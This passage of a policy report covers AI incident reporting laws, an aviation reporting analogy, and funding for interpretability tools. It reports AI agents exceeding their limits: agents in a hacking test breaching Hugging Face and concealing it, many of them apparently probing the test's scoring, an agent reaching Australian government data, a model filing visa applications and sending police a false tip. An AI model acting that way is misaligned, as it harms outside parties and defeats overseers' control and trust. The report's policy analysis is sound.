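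Public sources are particularly poor on security. Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported. A government scheme could supply information that newspapers don't.

Governments could also pay for part of the AIID's upkeep. McGregor's political objection applies mainly to collecting new evidence against companies, whereas the AIID's editors organise reports that anyone, including a plaintiff's lawyer, can already read. A grant would help the AIID keep recording scams, chatbot harms and false court filings while officials built the security scheme, and developers would not have to provide any documents.

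## Should developers have to report incidents, and to whom?

California, the European Union and New York have passed laws that make AI developers report certain incidents to the authorities. These laws could produce developers' own accounts of their failures, which the editors of public databases can't get. But they define incidents narrowly. California's definition didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, the best-documented AI incident of the year.

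### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or tampering with or theft of them, that leads to injury or death
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
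- loss of control of a model that leads to injury or death
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must also give the public a way to submit them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

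The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report "serious incidents", a term that covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One, in Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most powerful ones. They have to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Developers that follow the code also submit a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

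Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for these systems, so this reporting duty has no practical effect yet. Officials must keep both kinds of report confidential.

New York's RAISE Act has not taken effect either. Developers will send reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Much of the final text, including the definition of an incident, comes from California's law, so individual reports will probably stay confidential in New York too.

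| | California SB 53 | EU, most powerful models | EU, high-risk systems | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm (under the code) | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 72 hours |
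| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to the police or another suitable authority | The Commission's AI Office | The national authority where the incident happened | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Nothing required | Nothing required | An annual report by the office |

The two American laws leave out most of what the AIID records. They wouldn't cover a law firm's false citations or a deepfake scam, and probably not a chatbot's bad response to a suicidal teenager. The European definition is much wider, because one death or one breach of fundamental rights can count as an incident. Reports under it could eventually provide data on discrimination in hiring, which newspapers rarely discover, but only officials would see them.

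### The exemption for testing

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody reported injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The law's fourth category of reportable incident comes closest, since the agents tried to hide what they had done, but they were taking part in a test of hacking ability, and the law also requires evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach.

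The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that responded to the breach, has a similar gap. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its models were responsible. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

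Legislators have a sensible reason for this exemption. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm officials with routine results and might discourage testing. A better rule would exempt behaviour that stays inside the test and cover anything that reaches someone else's systems. This rule should produce a manageable number of reports. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half of them reached an outside party. He thinks the true total is above 80. If half of those also reached outsiders, officials would have received about 40 reports.

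California may close the gap. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are still proposals, so the current definition remains in force.

### Bills and demands in Washington

Moran had already introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. Unlike H.R. 9333, it would make reporting compulsory from the start. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and the department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious ones to congressional leaders and committee chairs. The department would decide which models and events to cover, in consultation with developers and other experts,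 according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Officials could then add new kinds of incident without waiting for Congress, but developers could use the consultation to argue for high thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make incident reporting one of a set of national duties that vary with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The original bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting, which could block California's proposed expansion. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released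 the full text. None of these bills had become law by early December.

The White House moved faster but did not create a legal duty. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. The next day the president's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The statement, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cited no penalty and left unclear how the requirement would be enforced.

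At a meeting on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In its summary of the meeting, the White House promised ways for companies to give "early warnings and systemized notifications", but the members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

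A day later NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A "near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies ask companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and to share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and a security centre at the NSA. They also encourage companies to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

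This definition covers the kind of testing accident that California's law missed, but a company could argue over the word "uninstructed". After the Hugging Face breach, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to calling the models "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her view that they had pursued a task OpenAI gave them, with a faulty reward. She meant this as a criticism of OpenAI, but a developer could use the same reasoning to claim that an attack was instructed and so did not have to be reported.

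Michael's process was still unfinished in mid-November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that he described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had announced no mandatory requirements. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and six companies agreed on dates for hiring auditors, setting internal controls and convening board committees. The task force's recommendations on federal oversight, which include a review of incident reporting, are due around the start of February 2027.

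### How voluntary disclosure worked

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide what to report, when and how. Two OpenAI incidents had very different results under this arrangement.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It published a technical report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, and METR and Redwood Research released their own accounts the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Other developers can use that finding to check their own tests, but a "short and plain statement" to California might not have included it.

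The outside investigators had only a few days on site, and OpenAI decided whether to let them in. GovAI says that voluntary investigations like these produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. The EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, so OpenAI's report to the EU did not guarantee one.

In the second incident, in June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare portal, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a Guardian report. TechRadar puts the delay between the incident and the notification at 84 days. The prime minister called the consequences for privacy minor. His government then accepted all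 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider mandatory notification within fixed periods.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI discovered the access in August, it took about 15 to 45 days to tell Australia. The other 40 to 70 days passed before OpenAI knew. Detection was also slow in Philadelphia, where an Anthropic model sent police a false tip on 18 July about a murder. Anthropic took 72 days to notice, then told the police within about two weeks.

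Every deadline in the table above depends on what the developer knows, and all but New York's clearly run from discovery or awareness. A developer that monitors its models badly therefore finds fewer incidents to report and can report them later, so a good law would also have to require monitoring. The voluntary practices ask companies to watch their agents at several levels and to keep logs that the agents can't alter. Officials would still need to check that companies do this. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that the government should not rely only on companies' own accounts.

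### Pilots' confessions

Proposals for AI incident reporting often draw on aviation, where the United States has collected reports of pilots' mistakes for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident there six weeks earlier. Nobody had warned TWA's pilots, although United had warned its own.

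The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It still runs the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA descriptions of what went wrong, with their names and contact details. Analysts read each report and may call the reporter for more information. They then remove the name and other identifying details and return a strip of the form to the reporter as proof of filing. NASA warns the FAA, airlines or manufacturers about urgent hazards they can fix, and puts a selection of the anonymised reports in a searchable public database.

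The immunity is limited. The FAA can still record a violation it learns about in another way, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the pilot has had no other violation in five years. The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the responsible authorities.

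NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. These numbers are good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, but much weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved, and no study appears to have isolated the effect of the reports. Many pilots also file to protect themselves, so the database overrepresents mistakes that someone else might have noticed. As with the AIID, the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens. The system's benefit is easier to see in individual cases, such as when someone corrects a confusing chart because of a report.

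### Six companies instead of thousands of pilots

Removing names from incident reports works in aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only six companies signed the White House accord on AI, so a reader would have a one-in-six chance of guessing which of them had filed an anonymous report, and almost any useful detail would improve the odds. Anyone who followed the news in October 2026 would recognise a report about a model that filed visa applications. California's annual summary has the same weakness, because if developers report only one incident in a year, the aggregated data will describe that incident.

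Immunity would also have to work differently for AI developers. The FAA can promise not to act against a pilot's licence because it controls the licence. But AI developers seem more afraid of lawsuits, and a regulator can't waive a family's right to sue. To protect developers, Congress would have to limit the use of incident reports in court. It has done this for accident investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Lawyers can't use the board's official accident report in a suit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual findings.

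Officials have considered legal protection mainly for the victims of AI attacks. At their November meeting, task force members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to lapse in December. The task force had instead warned AI developers in its October statement that it would not tolerate late notification.

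Having few reporters makes it easier to investigate each incident in depth. NASA can't investigate 100,000 events, so it looks for patterns. With a few dozen AI incidents a year, investigators could examine each one at least as thoroughly as METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach. AI incidents that reach outsiders might therefore suit the NTSB's method better than NASA's.

NASA's approach still suits near-misses, especially if individuals can report them. The large developers employ thousands of engineers, and an engineer who sees a monitoring system fail is in a similar position to a pilot who strays from the correct altitude. A confidential channel would let officials hear about problems that the company had decided not to report. But a team of ten could easily work out who had written the report, and OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October may have made engineers more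 worried about their jobs. Engineers who report would need protection from retaliation by their employer as well as from punishment by the government.

People other than developers could also report incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting because people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business. It also cites a University of Toronto experiment in which openly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. When such a model runs on someone else's computer, its developer may never learn what it did. Reports would have to come from the people who run these agents and from their victims. There are enough of them for anonymous reporting to work.

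### A regulator, a separate body or a public database?

A regulator can compel companies to report incidents, fine those that hide them and order dangerous systems shut down. These powers matter most when people are still at risk. But companies will let their lawyers write the reports, so the regulator may get only the legal minimum, which in California doesn't include the incident's cause.

A public body that is separate in practice can promise more confidentiality, which should make engineers more candid. The Super Intelligence Force isn't separate, because one of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission and it plans to coordinate law enforcement with that commission and the Justice Department. CAISSI would in principle be a better recipient, as it has the technical staff and no power to punish anyone. But after CAISSI's troubles in 2026, developers couldn't be sure who would read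 their reports, and the public might not learn anything from them.

NASA's independence from the FAA is based on custom and agreement as well as law, and it has lasted through many presidencies. An equivalent body for AI would need secure funding and a duty to publish its findings by a deadline. The regulator could fund it, as in aviation, or developers could pay a fee.

A public database is the only one of the three that helps victims, researchers and small companies directly. It also makes officials less likely to ignore a report, because outsiders can see that they have received it. But developers won't publish unfixed weaknesses or detailed accounts of their own negligence. They shouldn't publish unfixed weaknesses anyway, because attackers could use them.

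Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for a national database, told Bloomberg Government that reports should be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near-misses and ordinary failures. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also wants to focus on critical incidents, because he thinks a broad duty to report would burden companies and produce a lot of useless data. Jeanmarie's division resembles aviation's, but mandatory reporting would also have to cover testing accidents that reach outsiders, even if nobody gets hurt.

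### One report for enforcement and learning

Developers could meet both needs with one report in two parts. The first part would contain facts that a regulator can check: what happened and when, which model was involved, when the company found out and whom it affected. The company would send this part to the regulator within 72 hours and notify the victims at the same time. After a short delay to fix any weakness, the regulator would pass a version without sensitive details to a public database such as the AIID. Companies could send the same first part to regulators in California, New York and Brussels instead of writing a new report for each. California's law already lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of the state's own.

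The second part would explain the causes, and the company would send it to the separate body perhaps 60 days later. The company's engineers could speculate about what went wrong, describe earlier warnings and suggest what other developers should check. Courts and regulators could not use this analysis against the company. The separate body would compare it with other cases and publish the lessons, including names only where the facts were already public.

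In the invented case of the chatbot whose safety filter stopped working in long conversations, this scheme would have the company send the engineer's March analysis to the separate body as a near-miss. Other developers could then test their own filters before the user dies in April. The family couldn't obtain the analysis from that body, but it could still demand the chat logs, the original bug report and the dates on which the company changed the filter, because those records existed whether or not the company filed a report. If the protection also covered them, a company could hide damaging documents by attaching them to a report.

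Even so, the two aims conflict over what the company knew. Hoefer notes that the details most useful for preventing the next incident are also valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor, and some of them may exist only in the protected analysis. Protection would therefore deny some victims a fair outcome for the sake of warnings that might save others. Jeanmarie thinks the conflict is smaller than it looks, because a company that reports incidents and acts on the lessons has documents to show a court that it took reasonable care. That helps a company that fixed the filter in March, but a company that reported the fault and didn't fix it would have created evidence against itself.

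The voluntary federal practices do not resolve this problem. They call for companies to keep model weights, logs and records of their models' reasoning, and to write a report after each incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by a lawyer who advises on such matters, notes that the practices do not address legal privilege and recommends having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. A company that follows this advice may investigate more freely, but its lawyers will have a reason to keep the results from CAISSI as well as from plaintiffs.

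Deliberate concealment calls for an exception. The FAA's immunity doesn't cover intentional violations, and an AI company that switched off a monitor to meet a release date shouldn't escape a fine by confessing afterwards. But someone has to read the protected analysis to find out that the act was deliberate. If the separate body refers such cases to the regulator, engineers will worry about how that body interprets their words. If it never refers them, the worst offenders get the most protection. A judge could decide whether to release a case to the regulator when the separate body asks, on grounds listed in the law. Companies would still hold back somewhat, but they would know before filing a report when the government could use it against them.

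## Who provides the tools for studying models from the inside?

Engineers who write an incident report can describe what a model did, but often can't explain why. To find out, researchers examine the calculations inside the model. They need a model whose weights they can load, software that reads and changes its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text), trained components that make those numbers easier to interpret, and enough computing power to run everything.

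The best-known trained component is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as legal language, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of changing activations. The researchers force three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to a high value while the model completes a sentence about truth, and it writes "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes a dozen lines of code and can run on a single good processor, but the same code would need a cluster for the largest open-weight models.

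| What a researcher needs | Main suppliers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A model with accessible weights | Developers such as Meta, Google and Mistral, usually through the hosting company Hugging Face | The developers |
| Software to read and change activations | TransformerLens, NNsight | Small donations for the first, a US government grant for the second |
| Trained components | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and researchers who train their own with SAELens | Google, donors and research grants |
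| Computing power | University clusters, the National Deep Inference Fabric | Universities and the US government |

### Twenty researchers, one model

Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote their paper, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes of memory. A high-end Nvidia processor of that time had 80 gigabytes, so holding one copy of the model took at least 11 processors.

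Most researchers have therefore worked on much weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Better open-weight models existed by then, and the researchers partly blame a lack of hardware and engineering help. They have an interest in that explanation because they run a service that supplies both, and some of the papers may have used small models because experiments on them are quicker. Still, researchers have to run a large model to check whether a finding holds in it.

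The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps selected open-weight models loaded on a supercomputer in Illinois. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with NNsight, NDIF's free software. NNsight records the experiment as a graph of operations, such as reading the activations of one layer, changing three of them and saving the output, and sends the graph to NDIF. The server inserts these operations into the model's own computation, runs it and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Users' experiments share one copy of the model, but none can permanently alter it because each experiment's changes apply only to its own run.

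Sharing saves money because researchers spend most of their time reading, thinking and writing code. If 20 people each need half an hour of processing a day on Llama 3.1 405B, separate copies would occupy 220 processors, which would be idle 98% of the time. One shared copy would need 11 processors and be busy for ten hours a day. But everyone may have to queue in the week before a conference deadline.

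Using a shared copy of a model can also be faster. When researchers ran models on their own allocation of a supercomputer, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF had already loaded the models, and sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF therefore finished first for models with three billion parameters or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a network of volunteers' computers that each hold a few layers of a model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster when an experiment changed activations, because Petals had to send them to the researcher's computer and back. NDIF's developers made these measurements themselves, and the largest model they tested had 66 billion parameters.

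Anthropic's internal system for the same purpose, Garçon, gives each user a separate copy of the model. Users can run any code they like, so sharing a copy would be unsafe. A rich company can afford a copy for each user, but most universities can't.

NDIF does not help researchers study closed models such as Claude and GPT. Its designers argue that companies could run the same system on their own servers without revealing the weights, and invite them to do so. Users of NDIF's hardware need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to its *The Fabric*, but anyone in the world can install NNsight on their own machines.

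### After April 2028

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF. In 2024 it announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University, with computing time from DeltaAI, another NSF project. *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a record on the federal award tracking site HigherGov, shows an agreement running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF pays in instalments and had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, leaving about $2.8 million of the announced sum to come.

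The full grant averages $2.25 million a year, far more than any community tool in this field receives. It pays for a permanent staff, which those tools lack. NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager alongside its five professors.

It is harder to tell how much researchers use the service. NDIF began with a pilot programme on Llama 3.1 405B and is now open to all eligible researchers. It also has a browser version, Workbench, for people who don't write code. But *The Fabric* gives no number of users or experiments, and it asks researchers to email NDIF when they publish so the team can track its impact. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) still describes most of NDIF's benefits in the future tense. NDIF could easily publish counts of users and of hours spent on each model, which would be the obvious evidence for a renewal.

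The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, data and models from public agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in 2024. In 2026, after the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, NSF announced a permanent operations center led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run the national portal, coordinate the suppliers of computing time, train users and move suitable parts of the pilot into long-term infrastructure.

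The award doesn't guarantee that NDIF will continue. NSF's announcement doesn't mention NDIF, and the two-year review lists it as one of the projects that use NAIRR's resources. NAIRR could keep supplying processors after April 2028, but somebody would still have to pay the engineers who load new models and maintain the sharing software. Without them, researchers would again have to request whole machines and set up their own copies of the models.

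### TransformerLens and its third maintainer

Neel Nanda, the DeepMind researcher who helped rescue Inspect Evals in 2025, created TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing the activations of language models. After he moved on to other work, requests from contributors piled up. In spring 2024 Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, asked the software engineer Bryce Meyer to take over. Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he worked part-time and in his first month answered every outstanding code contribution, many of which had been waiting for quite some time. He merged about 30 of them, from around 20 people.

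New kinds of model were harder to support, because TransformerLens had a single implementation of a language model and its volunteers had to rewrite every new architecture to fit it. The shared implementation let researchers use the same experiment on many models, but each rewrite took a lot of work and could differ slightly from the original. Even with a small difference, a researcher might publish a finding about the copy that isn't true of the real model. Missing models were among users' most common complaints in 2024, and the list of requests kept growing.

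Meyer's solution was to wrap the versions of models that Hugging Face already maintains instead of rewriting them. In 2025 he asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of this work, plus $3,000 for a mentee, and said that $30,000 would cover him for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the two months and declared a conflict of interest, since he had created the library and his own projects would benefit. A commenter there counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research. NDIF's grant is worth about 37 times as much per year as Meyer would earn at $10,000 for two months.

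Meyer found enough money to work full-time until the end of 2025, then needed to step back before the new version was ready. Jonah Larson, a former colleague Meyer had introduced to the project, became the main maintainer in February 2026. Larson (2026) announced the release on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0*. The new version supports 48 architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0, and about 9,000 individual models.

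The handover went well, partly because of luck. Larson had followed the redesign since the previous summer and contributed code since the autumn, and Meyer was still available to answer questions. But both successors were found because one person happened to know another. No organisation was responsible for finding a replacement, and Larson's announcement doesn't mention who pays him.

The change also created work for users. The old version adjusted a model's weights on loading to make some analyses simpler, while the new one does this only if the user asks. Researchers who miss this may get different numbers from the same experiment. At launch, version 3.0 also had no settled method for spreading a model across several processors, so it might not be able to run the largest of the 9,000 models it supported. Larson intends to remove the old loading system in the next major version. Published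 experiments that use it will then need either an old copy of the library or some rewriting.

If TransformerLens had been discontinued, researchers could have used something else. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed it against NNsight and two other libraries, pyvene and baukit, on models small enough for one machine. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights to its own format, but the four took mostly similar times to run the experiment itself. But the people behind those 500 repositories would have had to rewrite their code for another library.

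### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAELens is software for training and analysing sparse autoencoders. Bloom started it, and it has added maintainers as it has grown. An older version of its package page, *SAE Lens*, lists him and David Chanin. By December 2025 SAELens listed four maintainers, so one can leave without the project having to find a successor. The library now belongs to Decode Research, a nonprofit project that also runs Neuronpedia.

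Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can look up a feature inside a model, see which texts activate it and test what happens when they strengthen it. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the first version in 2023 as a game in which players guessed what individual neurons in GPT-2 responded to. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations and that half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and rebuilt the site around sparse autoencoders.

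His funding appeal shows what one person needed to run it. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* asks for $250,000 for a year and breaks the sum down:

- $90,000 for taxes
- $36,000–60,000 for servers and databases
- $36,000 for contractors and other help
- the rest, $5,000–7,000 a month, for living costs

More than a third of the donation would have gone to federal, state and local taxes, a larger share than Inspect Evals lost to value added tax. Lin was working over 70 hours a week and did all the programming, design, repairs and fundraising himself. His earlier grants ran out on 9 February 2024, and he paid the bills from his savings until the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, gave him a year's funding. Other donors followed. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) still described Lin as the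 site's primary contributor, but by then Decode Research operated the site and had a fiscal sponsor to handle donations. Decode's donation page, *Decode*, raises money for Neuronpedia and SAELens together.

In March 2025 Lin published the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, including over 50 million explanations of features in 11 models. He had paused most other changes for two months to prepare the release. Anyone can now run a public or private copy, but Lin expected his own team to keep doing most of the work for some time because outsiders didn't know the code well enough.

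Nobody appears to have counted the interpretability tools that researchers have abandoned. The histories of these three suggest that such a count would miss much of the loss, because the projects survived but their developers replaced large parts of them, and each replacement left some earlier work unsupported.

### What Google and Anthropic gave away

Developers have supplied the components that are most expensive to make. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of trained sparse autoencoders and similar components for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Training them requires running a model over enormous amounts of text and recording its activations, once for each layer. A doctoral student can download the trained components and start directly on a research question.

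Finished components need hardly any maintenance, because neither they nor the model they describe will change, but they become less interesting over time. An autoencoder trained on one model generally doesn't work on the next, so Google had to make a new collection for a later generation of Gemma. Neuronpedia added that collection, Gemma Scope 2, in January 2026. If Google stops making these collections, outsiders will have excellent tools for studying models that fewer and fewer people use.

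Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced open-source code that produces an attribution graph, a partial map of the steps between a prompt and a model's answer. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the graph might show the model first arriving at "Texas" and then at "Austin". Researchers can test the map by suppressing the "Texas" step and checking whether the answer changes.

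Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library, mentored by two of the company's researchers. Decode Research built the website that displays the graphs, and the graphs for Gemma rely on components from Gemma Scope. Outsiders therefore got a tool that combined work from two competing companies and a nonprofit. In its announcement, Anthropic invited bug reports but named no long-term maintainer for the code. Neuronpedia seems to have taken on much of that work. It announced new circuit-tracing features on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in August 2025, January 2026 and April 2026.

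Outsiders can't use the code on Claude, because it requires a model's weights and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's. Anthropic demonstrated the code on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have about two billion and one billion parameters. A university group can therefore learn how a small Google model does multi-step reasoning, but not whether Claude does it the same way.

This limit probably makes it easier for companies to share their tools, since a tool that works only on open-weight models reveals nothing about Claude or Gemini. The companies share methods and small models, but not their largest models.

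### Nvidia buys the warehouse

Almost everything described so far depends on Hugging Face. It stores most of the open-weight models, and its *Neuronpedia* page lists 35 models that Neuronpedia keeps there. NDIF relies on it to check permissions, because users must download a model's description from Hugging Face before sending an experiment, and the model's developer controls access there. TransformerLens 3.0 wraps Hugging Face's software.

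On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, reports that the price is about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. A year earlier Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, and its chief executive had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to Lilly (2026) in *It's Official*. The purchase still needed regulators' approval when Nvidia announced it.

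Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that users could choose any software, cloud provider or make of chip. There is some reason to believe him, because people who download open-weight models need processors to run them, and Nvidia sells most of those. Tom's Hardware likewise links the purchase to Nvidia's wish for growing demand. Nvidia would have less interest in openness if a competitor's chips became the best choice for open models. It would then be more tempted to give its own hardware better support than to ban other companies' chips outright.

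Unlike most customers, interpretability researchers worry about whether old models will stay available, because nobody can repeat an experiment from 2024 without the exact weights it used. Huang's statement doesn't cover how long files will stay online or what it will cost to store them, and a promise in a company blog post isn't binding. So far there is no sign of trouble. Hugging Face's software library added support for a new model from the French company Mistral on 29 October, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), but that was only eight weeks after the announcement, which is too early to prove much.

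Dependence on one host was a problem before Nvidia became involved. Hugging Face was still independent in 2025, when its new loading software stopped some safety evaluations from working, and in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into it.

Alternatives exist, though none replaces the whole service. NDIF publishes its server code, so another university could host models in the same way. NNsight works with any model written in PyTorch, the standard programming framework, and Meyer designed the new TransformerLens to accept models from outside Hugging Face with some configuration. Users can export Neuronpedia's data and load it elsewhere. A reserve copy of the most-studied models would be cheap. A hundred models as large as Llama 3.1 405B would fill 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a university computing centre. The archive would need the developers' permission for models with restricted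 licences, and somebody would have to choose which models to include.

### Should the public pay for tools that soon go out of date?

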